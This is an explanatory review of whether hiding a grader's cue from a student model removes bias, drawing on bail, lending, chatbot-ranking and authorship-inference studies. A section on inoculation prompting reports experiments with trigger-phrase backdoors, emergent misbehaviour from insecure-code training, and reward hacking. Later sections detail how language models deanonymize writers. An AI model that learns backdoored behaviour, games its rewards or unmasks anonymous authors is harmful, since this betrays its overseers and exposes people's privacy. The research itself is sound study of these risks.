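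The algorithm recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the gap was still 7.9 points, about three quarters of the total. With a simpler regression model, the gap was 9.1 points overall and 6.7 points among defendants with the same misconduct potential, so the gap does not depend on a sophisticated algorithm.

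Most of the racial gap was among defendants who would go on to commit misconduct. The published estimates imply that the algorithm would release about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap was statistically significant only at low release rates.

These figures show that leaving out race did not make the recommendations independent of race. They do not show that the algorithm worked out anyone's race, or that it copied anyone's mistakes, since this kind of gap can appear even when every label is correct.

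**Example: a gap without a wrong label**

A hypothetical example has two groups of 100 defendants each. In both groups, 60% of people with an earlier arrest and 20% of people without one would commit misconduct. An algorithm releases only people without an earlier arrest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with an earlier arrest | 50 | 25 |
| Defendants who would commit misconduct | 40 | 30 |
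| Of these, defendants the algorithm releases | 10 (25%) | 15 (50%) |

The algorithm treats an earlier arrest the same way in both groups, and knowing a defendant's group would not improve its predictions. But among defendants who would commit misconduct, it releases those in group B twice as often as those in the other group, because fewer of them have an earlier arrest that would identify them as a risk.

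In the score formula, this gap comes from E[Y | X], the student's estimate of the truth, while the harm from a grader's bias comes from b·E[C | X]. Arnold and colleagues deliberately count both as discrimination. A developer who withholds a cue is trying to remove only the grader's bias, so the 7.9 points cannot be used to estimate how much of that bias would remain.

### What images and loan records reveal

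The bail study measures recommendations and does not report how well the remaining data predict race. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of prediction on medical images and found that models could predict patients' recorded race, including from degraded images. This is evidence that a model can recover an attribute from an input that nobody designed to contain it. The finding does not establish whether a model trained for diagnosis would use the attribute.

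*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the other side, that deletion can remove information the remaining data do not replace. The study examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. According to the paper, such lenders exclude protected characteristics and proxies for them from their models. Coots and colleagues had all the variables the lender used to estimate risk, and they estimated borrowers' race using BISG and their gender from first names.

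If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The lender therefore seemed to charge Black borrowers too little for their risk, and women too much.

To find out why, Coots and colleagues trained two models on the lender's variables to predict default. One was blind to race and gender, and the other also received the estimates of race and gender. The blind model predicted too few defaults among Black borrowers and slightly too many among women. The model with race and gender corrected both errors.

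If the lender's variables had encoded race and gender completely, and the blind model had made full use of them, its predictions would already have been right on average for each group. The correction means that some of the information was missing. The two models are reconstructions, because the lender kept its risk score secret, but the actual interest rates support the same conclusion. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

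The two models had nearly the same overall accuracy as measured by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random borrower who defaults than to a random borrower who repays. The AUC was 0.665 for the blind model and 0.667 for the other. A developer who compared only these numbers might conclude that the proxies had fully replaced race and gender. The developer would see the errors only by comparing predictions with outcomes within each group.

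The loan study therefore limits the claim that a removed attribute stays in the data. Redundant encoding is a matter of degree, and even a dataset with thousands of financial details can encode race and gender incompletely. Incomplete encoding helps a developer who wants to hide a grader's cue, but it caused errors for the lender because group membership helped predict real defaults.

### True outcomes and biased labels

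The analogy with supervision is weakest where the labels record events, such as loan defaults, that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the borrower. If default rates differ between groups with otherwise similar records, a model that recovers group membership becomes more accurate, and the objection to using it is legal or moral. In contrast, a student that recovers polish gets better at predicting the grader's judgments but worse at predicting the truth.

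The analogy is closest where labels depend on a fallible judgement about people. Arrests are an intermediate case. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, point out that police tend to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans. The misconduct measure in the New York study included new arrests, so some of its labels may reflect police attention as well as conduct, with the police in the role of the grader.

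Ceccon and colleagues also ran experiments that come very close to withholding. In the training labels of seven datasets, five tabular and two of medical images, they changed a share f of the favourable outcomes in a disadvantaged group to unfavourable ones. They left the test labels unaltered. Their models predicted outcomes from features other than the protected attribute. The team varied how well these features revealed the group, either by adding a noisy copy of the protected attribute or by removing its strongest predictors one at a time.

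They report that label bias combined with proxies can cause far more discrimination than a shortage of training examples from the disadvantaged group, a problem they say researchers have overemphasized. The earlier account of leakage would predict this result.

The threshold for verdicts applies here too. Suppose a person's features make it clear that they deserve a favourable outcome, and let q be the probability, given those features, that they belong to the disadvantaged group. The training label is then wrong with probability f × q, so a model that outputs the more likely label gives the wrong answer when f × q exceeds one half.

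| Share of favourable labels changed (f) | How sure of the group the model must be before it errs |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | It never errs |
| 60% | More than 83% |
| 80% | More than 63% |
| 90% | More than 56% |

The stronger the bias in the labels, the weaker the proxies that are enough to pass it on.

Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from everything else and calculating its AUC. A developer could do the same for polish, but the result would overstate leakage wherever the attribute is related to the truth. In one of their datasets, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. Any feature that predicts income therefore also predicts gender to some extent, even if it doesn't help predict gender among people with the same income. To measure leakage, the developer would have to test the classifier within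 groups of answers of equal quality, which requires some correct labels.

### When a correlated feature counts as a proxy

A feature can reveal an attribute without influencing a model for that reason. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares existing definitions of the term and distinguishes a feature's ability to predict the attribute from the model's use of the feature.

Capacity alone is a very weak criterion, because almost any two interesting facts about people correlate at least weakly. Capacity also depends on which other features the model has. The language a family speaks at home predicts whether its members are immigrants much better when combined with the country they live in. In the extreme case, a feature that reveals nothing by itself can determine the attribute exactly when combined with another. Inspecting features one at a time would miss such pairs.

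Even capacity and use together may not make an input a proxy. Tschantz gives the example of a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test. The test result correlates with race and the model uses it, but calling it a proxy for race seems odd, since the gene has much more to do with the disease than race does.

Use is also hard to define. Suppose a model adds a point when an answer opens with a summary and takes off a point for the length the summary adds. Someone who changes the summary but holds the length fixed will see the score change and conclude that the model uses summaries, while someone who lets the length change as it normally would will see no effect. Tschantz discusses published definitions that correspond to each of these tests, and neither is simply wrong.

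An auditor can also test whether the suspected proxy is substituting for the missing attribute by training one model without the attribute and another with it, then comparing how heavily each relies on the proxy. If the reliance is lower when the attribute is available, the proxy was probably substituting for it. Tschantz notes that the result can depend on the training method. Some methods divide the weight equally between two equally useful features, so the reliance on each falls by half when both are present, regardless of which was substituting for the other.

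Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, argues that no analysis of the word "proxy" alone can settle such disputes. Hellman groups the existing accounts into three families and finds cases that each one misses:

- **Statistical accounts.** On the version by Prince and Schwarcz, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. A life insurer's algorithm that uses membership of a Facebook support group for a genetic disease fits this well. A lender's use of postcodes does not, because postcodes also reflect income and wealth and would help to predict repayment even among people of the same race.
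- **Historical accounts.** A feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains its connection with the protected attribute. This covers postcodes but probably not the support group, which people would join even in a society that had never discriminated against them.
- **Intentional accounts.** A feature is a proxy if someone chose it in order to select people by the protected attribute. In 1979, the US Supreme Court took this approach to a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs. Almost 98% of veterans were men, but the Court asked whether legislators had adopted the law because of its effect on women. By this standard, a learning algorithm hardly ever uses a proxy unless a person tells it to.

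Hellman answers that the right account depends on the concept's purpose. In discrimination law, the purpose is to decide when to treat a neutral trait as if it were the protected one, and that decision depends on why the law protects race or sex.

The purpose is simpler when a developer withholds a cue from a student. A feature does harm if it leads the student to predict the grader's errors, regardless of its history or anyone's intentions. The statistical accounts are therefore the most useful here, and the contrast between the support group and the postcode also applies. A stock phrase that predicts high scores only because it tends to accompany bullet points is like the support group, and deleting it removes no evidence of quality. An opening summary may be more like the postcode, if it accompanies bullet points but is also more common in good answers. Deleting summaries then removes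 some evidence of quality, while keeping them helps the student predict the grader's bonus for polish.

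## The case for showing the student the cue and then holding it fixed

Some economists and legal scholars agree that a removed attribute still influences a model through proxies, and conclude that removing it is a mistake. They would instead show the model the attribute during training and then give every case the same value when the model makes predictions.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this method for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a service. It has two steps:

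1. Fit the model with the attribute included, so that every other feature gets only the weight it earns once the attribute is taken into account.
2. Predict with the attribute set to its average for everyone, so that it cannot affect how cases compare.

A developer whose grader gives polished answers higher scores would train the student on answers together with a measure of their polish, and then score every new answer as if it had average polish.

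### Where the effect of a hidden cue goes

**Example: one cue and one proxy**

Suppose a set of answers are all equally good, and the grader's score for each includes 0.5 times its polish, plus noise. One feature of the text, such as the use of stock phrases, has a correlation of 0.9 with polish but no effect of its own on the grader. Polish and this feature are both standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

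In these units, the best straight-line guess at polish is 0.9 times the proxy. The rest of the polish is unrelated to the proxy, so

score = 0.5 × polish + noise = 0.45 × proxy + 0.5 × (rest of the polish) + noise

A student that sees only the proxy therefore gives it a weight of 0.45. A student that sees both gives polish a weight of 0.5 and the proxy a weight of 0, because the proxy adds nothing once polish is known. The last column compares two of these answers, one 2 units higher than the other on both polish and the proxy.

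| What the student sees | Weight on polish | Weight on proxy | Gap between the two predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, in training and in use | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| No polish | – | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Polish in training, then the same value for every answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Withholding removes only a tenth of the unfair gap, while holding polish fixed removes all of it.

### Two methods for bail decisions

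Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply this argument to US criminal justice. They reviewed eight widely used risk-assessment tools and found that all leave out race but include some measure of past crime, which is likely to correlate with race.

They illustrate the problem with 100 imaginary defendants, half Black and half white. A criminal record is more common among the Black defendants (80%) than the white ones (30%). In a model without race, having a record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk of missing a court date. With race included, a record adds 54.1 points. The other 16.6 points come from the record standing in for race.

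Yang and Dobbie propose two remedies. The first, "colorblinding inputs," is Pope and Sydnor's method. The second, "minorities as whites," fits the model to white defendants only and then applies it to everyone. Because race does not vary among white defendants, no other feature can serve as a proxy for it.

| Model in the imaginary example | Average predicted risk, white defendants | Average predicted risk, Black defendants |
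|---|---|---|
| Race used | 20% | 80% |
| Race left out | 32% | 67% |
| Colorblinding inputs | 37% | 64% |
| Minorities as whites | 20% | 53% |

A gap remains under both remedies because a larger share of the Black defendants have a record, and a record predicts missed court dates even among people of the same race. Both remedies keep this part of a proxy's predictive value, which a developer would lose by deleting the proxy.

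**Results from New York**

Yang and Dobbie tested both methods on 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, all involving Black or white men who were free before trial. Their models predicted missed court dates from 11 inputs, such as age, current charge and past convictions. Every input correlated with race. For example, drink-driving charges were three times as common among white defendants, who were also less likely to miss court. Such a charge lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points in the model that included race and 7.2 points in the model that didn't.

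They then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

| Model | Black share of released defendants | Share of released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Race used | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race left out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Colorblinding inputs | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Minorities as whites | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Yang and Dobbie estimate that, compared with leaving race out, colorblinding inputs would have led to the release of about 3,500 more Black defendants across the city and to 76 more missed court appearances.

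These results support the argument only modestly. Leaving race out achieved about 87% of the change that the colorblinding-inputs method achieved. At a release rate of 70%, the minorities-as-whites method did no better than leaving race out. This is probably because the 11 inputs are fairly weak proxies for race, since most of their weights barely changed when race was removed. Holding the cue fixed should matter more where the proxies are strong.

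Missed court dates, like loan defaults, are recorded events, so the New York data cannot test whether holding a cue fixed corrects a grader's bias.

**Learning only from plain answers**

For a grader who likes polish, the equivalent of the "minorities as whites" method is to train the student only on answers that had no polish when the grader scored them. Those scores include no bonus for polish, so the student has no bonus to learn, even if the text of other answers contains many traces of polish. In the earlier example with pairs, the developer would drop every pair in which one answer is much more polished than the other, which removes all 20 pairs the grader got wrong.

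With this method, the developer only needs to recognise answers without polish, not work out how many points polish is worth. However, the method uses less data. In New York, for example, white defendants accounted for only 24% of the cases. Plain answers may also differ from the rest in other ways. If nobody writes long technical answers without headings, the student will have no examples of them and must extrapolate from shorter plain answers.

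Yang and Dobbie's related reason for fitting the model to white defendants is that biased policing may have distorted their arrest records less. By the same logic, a developer should choose the cases where the grader is most reliable, which may not be the ones without the cue.

### Length and style in chatbot rankings

Developers of chatbot rankings already hold cues fixed. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline chatbot. The judge tends to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what it would prefer if both answers were the same length. They fit a model of the judge's choices with three terms:

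log-odds of winning = chatbot + difference in length + difficulty of the instruction

They then set the difference in length to zero and recalculate the chatbot's win rate.

To test the correction, the researchers told chatbots to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Before the correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on the instruction. With length held fixed, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

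The correction also brought the ranking closer to human opinion. The ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots. The improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that length can still affect the corrected score. When only the length requested from one chatbot changed, its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

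Chatbot Arena introduced a similar correction called style control in 2024. Its ranking model includes terms for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold type, which separates a chatbot's rating from the effect of its style.

Both corrections adjust a ranking after the judging is over. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the same approach could correct the rewards used to train chatbots, but they did not try it.

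### Naming an unwanted trait during training

A language model can also learn about a cue from an instruction. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish once the instruction was removed, but it still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still often used Spanish but mostly stopped writing in capitals.

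In a second test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without an instruction, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included the instruction, the model learned to answer in French. This test is closer to Pope and Sydnor's method, because the instruction marks which examples have the trait.

The method also reduced a more serious problem. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many other situations. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training sets that have this effect. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, but the broader misbehaviour became much rarer with all three.

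Regression cannot explain the first test, because every training example carried the same instruction and a regression cannot estimate the effect of a feature that never varies. Tan and colleagues suggest that the method works because the model can already follow the instruction. If the instruction alone makes Spanish answers likely, training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

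To test this explanation, they first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. This approach worked less well with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals. In the insecure-code experiment, an instruction that sounded similar but did not mention the flaw gave no protection.

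Tan and colleagues also cite a case study by Azarbal and colleagues in which removing explanatory context from the training examples led to more reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Critics of withholding would expect this result.

A version for biased graders might add a note to each training example saying that the scores favour polished answers, then drop the note after training. Tan and colleagues did not test this, and their experiments concern how a model writes or behaves, not how it judges other people's answers. They also found that suppressed traits can return. For example, a prompt that mentioned the security of the model's code could still bring out the broader misbehaviour.

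### When nobody has recorded the cue

A developer cannot hold a cue fixed without knowing its value in the training data. This is a practical obstacle in lending, where US rules generally bar creditors from asking about an applicant's race. Prince and Schwarcz suggest requiring firms to collect such data and to use models that isolate the predictive power of other features.

The obstacle is smaller for a developer choosing between showing a cue and withholding it, because anyone who can strip the formatting from an answer can also record that formatting first. Neither method works for a cue that nobody has noticed.

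The record also has to be accurate. In the example with one proxy, suppose 20% of the variation in the recorded polish is measurement error. The student then uses the proxy to correct the record, and the proxy's weight rises from 0 to 0.26, more than half of what it would be with no record. A count of bullet points could contain this kind of error if the grader responds to a general impression of neatness.

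With language models, a rough description of the cue may be enough. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger phrase in the user's request, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the phrase. The model learned to misbehave whenever the trigger appeared. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" greatly reduced this effect, although it did not identify the trigger or the affected examples. Instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

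### When the cue's effect is hard to separate

Suppose the grader relies on polish only when questions are hard, adding 0.5 points per unit on those and nothing on easy ones. A flexible student can learn both rules, but the result depends on the value at which the developer fixes polish. At 2 units, answers to hard questions all get a 1-point bonus that answers to easy questions don't, whereas at zero no answer gets a bonus. The safest value is therefore the one at which the grader makes no error, which may not be the average.

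Yang and Dobbie discuss a further problem with complex models, raised by the legal scholar Talia Gillis. She used a method that automatically drops less useful inputs. It kept race in some random samples of the data and dropped it in others, so race had no stable weight to hold fixed. Yang and Dobbie reply that developers can either remove, before training, the part of each input that correlates with race or fit the model to white defendants only. They acknowledge that the first approach needs more research for complex models.

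A cue's effect is also hard to separate from real differences in quality. Dubois and colleagues showed this by deliberately gaming their own test. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the answers were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The shortened answers were bad, but the correction attributed their losses to length, so the win rate rose from 3.7% without length control to 25.9% with it. To fix this, they penalised large weights on length, so that the statistical model attributes poor results to the chatbot first. This reduced the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

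The same could happen with polish if careful writers both format and reason well. The weight on polish would then partly reflect real quality, and holding polish fixed would discard that information. Withholding polish also loses it, except for what the student can recover from proxies.

### When the proxy is nearly a copy of the cue

If polish and its proxy always move together, we cannot tell from the training data which of them the grader responds to. A weight of 0.5 on polish and 0 on the proxy fits the scores as well as the reverse. Many training methods would give each a weight of 0.25, and holding polish fixed would then remove only half of the bias.

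When the proxy is nearly perfect, the correct weights exist but are hard to estimate. The table continues the earlier example, with 1,000 scores and a noise standard deviation of 1. The third column gives the standard error of the proxy's weight, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the correct value of 0.

| Correlation between polish and proxy | Proxy's weight if polish is withheld | Standard error of the proxy's weight if polish is shown |
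|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

At a correlation of 0.9, showing the polish is clearly better. At 0.999, the estimate is so unreliable that the student may end up more biased than if the developer had withheld the polish, and the bias could go in either direction. More data helps, but matching the precision of the 0.9 row at 0.999 would take about 95 times as many scores.

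A developer who can still consult the grader can do better by breaking the correlation. They could add formatting to a random half of the answers, remove it from the rest, and have the grader rescore them all. Formatting would then be unrelated to wording, and the student could learn the effect of each separately. Soumik's pairs of answers that differ only in markdown show that such data is easy to produce for formatting. It is much harder to produce for a cue like topic, because changing an answer's topic also changes its content.

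## How much of a grader's cues can be recovered from text

Whether to withhold a cue or hold it fixed depends on how much the rest of the input reveals about it. Researchers have measured how well models can tell from a text which system produced it, who wrote it and, less directly, who graded it.

### The source of an answer

An answer's wording can reveal which model wrote it, even after a developer deletes the model's name. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

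With four smaller models trained to follow instructions, accuracy was 96.3%, against 25% for guessing. The team also tried to suppress the differences between these models through the prompt. Asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy to 93.0%, and asking for text without lists, bold type or other formatting lowered it to 91.4%.

A developer who withholds formatting would strip it from finished answers instead of asking for plain ones. Sun and colleagues ran several tests that similarly alter the answer before the classifier sees it.

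| What the classifier saw | Accuracy, five chat models |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

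Formatting alone identifies the source fairly well, yet removing it lowers the classifier's accuracy by only two percentage points, because the words carry the same information. A basic classifier that used only single words and word pairs was right 85.5% of the time, helped by phrases such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" for Claude. The source can still be identified after the text is translated into Chinese, which removes the English phrases, so the language models must also differ in content. For example, ChatGPT tends to give detailed explanations where Claude is brief.

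Better text encoders, which turn text into numbers for a classifier, recovered more of the cues. Accuracy on the chat models rose from 90.8% with ELMo, an encoder from 2018, to 97.1% with LLM2vec, from 2024, which cut the error rate by about two thirds. On models without chat training, whose sources are harder to tell apart, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 87.3%.

Some facts about an answer's origin leave little trace in its text. Language models choose each word partly at random, in a way developers can adjust. When Sun and colleagues generated answers from one Llama model under four such settings, the classifier told pairs of settings apart with only 50.0% to 59.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of classifier had recognised sources almost perfectly, so the settings probably left little to detect. Different sizes of one model were easier to tell apart than these settings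 but harder than different sources, with 59.8% accuracy across four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%.

**Equal quality and new sources**

Leakage is only what the text reveals among equally good answers. Sun and colleagues did not compare answers of equal quality, but their result is still informative. Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies at each level of quality, so their classifier's 97.1% overall accuracy is also its average accuracy among equally good answers. Unless quality alone nearly identifies the source, the source leaks almost completely.

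The classifier had an easier task than it would face in use, because its test answers came from the same models as its training answers. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on text from the oldest of four versions in each of five model families, then tested them on newer versions and unfamiliar kinds of text. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 65.3% for the method that Sun and colleagues used, and from 99.7% to 74.3% for Ko, Lee and colleagues' own method.

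Withholding can fail despite this drop, because a student learns the grader's bonus from its training data, where the source is easiest to recognise. The student may misidentify new sources that appear later, but it will still give the bonus to answers that resemble the favoured source.

Recent chatbots can recognise a text's source without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, showed them stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35.1% of texts from the other eight. It and two other chatbots attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's model Kimi K3 to Claude. A student that had learned to favour Claude's answers might well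 favour Kimi K3's too.

**Example: guessing the formatting from the source**

Recognising which model wrote an answer also helps a student guess the answer's polish, because each model has its own formatting habits, as Sun and colleagues found. Suppose half the answers come from a model that uses headings 80% of the time, and half from an equally good model that uses them 20% of the time. The developer strips the headings, but the student can still identify the model from the words with 95% accuracy.

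Among answers that read like the first model's, 77% had headings (0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20%), compared with 23% of the rest. By the formula for leakage as a share of variance, the source has a leakage of 0.81, but the headings have only 0.29. In the earlier example with scores, the answers tied at a leakage of 0.6, so a leakage of 0.29 would not put the wrong answer ahead. It would if the correct answer were better by only 0.1. Any other traces of formatting in the text would add to the 0.29.

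### The author of a text

Until a few years ago, programs that inferred facts about an author mostly dealt with age and gender, and researchers had to train them for each task. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that general-purpose language models could infer much more. The team read 520 Reddit profiles and recorded what they could work out about each author, such as location, income, occupation and education. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85.5% of the time. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest.

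The team then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that deletes place names, ages, employers and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Many clues were not on the anonymiser's list, such as a commenter's complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Anonymising cut accuracy by 41 percentage points for the facts the human readers had found easiest to infer, but by only 8 points for the hardest. The study covers only facts that a careful reader could infer, so its figures would not apply to authors who leave no such clues.

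*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2026) found a similar gap in 144 court judgments. One tool masked 99.7% of direct identifiers such as names, yet a language model could still infer about two thirds of the personal information in the originals. A developer who checks that a redacted input has no headings or bullet points left would likewise be measuring what was removed, not what can still be inferred.

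**When the grader is the author**

Peer reviewers are graders, and their reviews can identify them. Desai and colleagues studied 15,136 reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews' text and authorship had never been public. Models saw one review at a time, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, adding a 3,672-name list of the conference's reviewers raised this from 55% to 76%. Most grading projects have far fewer graders than that.

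These results are about the words a grader writes, so they matter when a student learns from written feedback with the grader's name removed. They do not show that one can tell from a paper who reviewed it.

Identification depended heavily on how well a model knew the writer. Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it had rated completely unfamiliar and 76% of those it had given the highest familiarity rating. On Reddit, it correctly attributed 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the relevant forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users with no recent posts there. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports the same pattern on a small scale, with Claude Opus 4.7 recognising a well-known technology writer from unpublished 150-word passages, but not people who had published nothing under their own names.

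A student that sees hundreds of comments by the same grader during training can learn that comments in that style come with low scores, even if it has never heard of the grader. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) measured how much samples of a person's work help identify that person's other writing. Their system judged whether a news article was by a particular journalist, in a test where half the articles were. Its F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the journalist's articles without wrongly attributing others to them, rose from 0.67 with 10 samples of the journalist's work to 0.83 with 500, levelling off at around 300. When the system had to pick the author without being given a particular journalist to check, its first choice was right only 7.8% of the time.

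The same contrast appears across languages and genres. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models, and the best could judge quite reliably whether two texts had the same author, with an AUC of 0.968. When models had to search a large collection for other texts by an author, the best succeeded only 26% of the time, even with five attempts. A student predicting a grader's bonus usually faces something closer to the easier task, since it only has to identify whether a text belongs to a favoured group.

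**Style and content**

A developer can change an answer's style more freely than its content, so it matters which of the two these models rely on. Style carries some of the information. *Better Call Claude* tests whether language models notice changes of author from one sentence to the next, and presents evidence that recent models respond to purely stylistic signals more than earlier work suggested. In its test with news articles, simple vocabulary measures such as average word length and the share of words that appear only once gave an F1 of 0.73 on their own.

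Content alone can be enough to identify a writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could match the two halves of a Reddit user's activity in different film forums, using only extracted film reviews. They set the system to answer only when confident, so that 90% of its matches were right. The share of users it matched rose with the number of films they had mentioned in both places, from 3.1% for one film to 48.1% for ten or more.

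The same team also gave models web access and summaries of 338 Hacker News profiles, with names and links removed. The models identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. These users had linked their profiles to their real identities, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

### What the topic gives away

When a grader's cue is the topic, a developer cannot withhold it from a student that has to judge the content. The developer can delete a topic label, but any answer that still makes sense will show what it is about.

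A text's topic can also indicate who graded it, which helps a student predict the labels if graders have different habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports such differences among four annotators who judged the same pairs of sentences. One chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. Because all four judged every pair, a pair's topic could not indicate which annotator gave a particular label. Many other projects divide the items among graders, often by expertise, so topic can help identify the grader.

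**Example: two graders and two subjects**

Suppose a project has medical and legal answers, all equally good, and one of its two graders gives every answer an extra point. This generous grader grades 90% of the medical answers and 10% of the legal ones. Even if the developer removes the graders' names, a student that predicts the average score for each subject will rate medical answers 0.9 points too high and legal answers 0.1 points too high, a gap of 0.8 points in favor of medical answers.

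If the project had assigned answers to graders at random, both subjects would get an extra 0.5 points and the gap would disappear. The gap also doesn't matter when the student only compares answers to the same question, because those answers get the same extra points.

**Recognising annotators from their examples**

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained the language model BERT to tell which worker had written an example. They used three datasets in which paid workers had written the questions or sentences. The model had to label each example as the work of one of the dataset's five most productive workers or as "other".

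| Dataset | Number of annotators | Recognition of the most productive annotators (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 0.80 for the top annotator |
| MNLI | 380 | Below 0.5 |

Annotators who had written a larger share of the dataset were generally recognized better. The top annotator for OpenBookQA had written 24% of the questions, while each MNLI annotator had written less than 10% of the examples.

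The team also tested whether adding the annotator's identity to the input helps a model with the task itself. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was not statistically significant. Inferring who wrote an example could therefore improve a model's accuracy.

Other results suggest that models do learn annotators' habits. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower when all the test questions came from workers absent from the training data than when the questions were split at random. For the most productive workers on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, moving some of a worker's questions into the training data raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points, so difficulty alone does not explain the lower accuracy on those workers' questions.

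These annotators wrote the examples, whereas a grader judges examples that someone else wrote. Recognising a grader from the graded item would therefore depend on how the project assigned items to graders. Geva and colleagues also did not separate what the annotators wrote about from how they phrased it.

Desai and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of topic, using 34 new research papers. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords for each paper and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. At least one was an author for 12% of papers. With the title and abstract, the figure was 53%. When the model saw the full text and had to name the author directly, it was right for 76%. Details of the specific problem thus helped the model identify authors much more than the broad topic did. The sample is small, and an abstract contains some of its authors' phrasing as well as their topic.

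### How to test for a cue

Recovering a source or an author shows what text can reveal in general. A developer needs to know how much a particular redacted input reveals to a particular student, and can find out by adapting the classifier test that Ceccon and colleagues used for proxies:

1. Record the cue for every item, then remove it from the input.
2. Take a copy of the student's base model, meaning the model as it was before any training on the grader's labels, and train it to predict the cue from the redacted input.
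3. Test the copy on new items, including questions and writers that it did not see in training.
4. Compare its accuracy with the best guess from the true answer alone, which again takes some correct labels.
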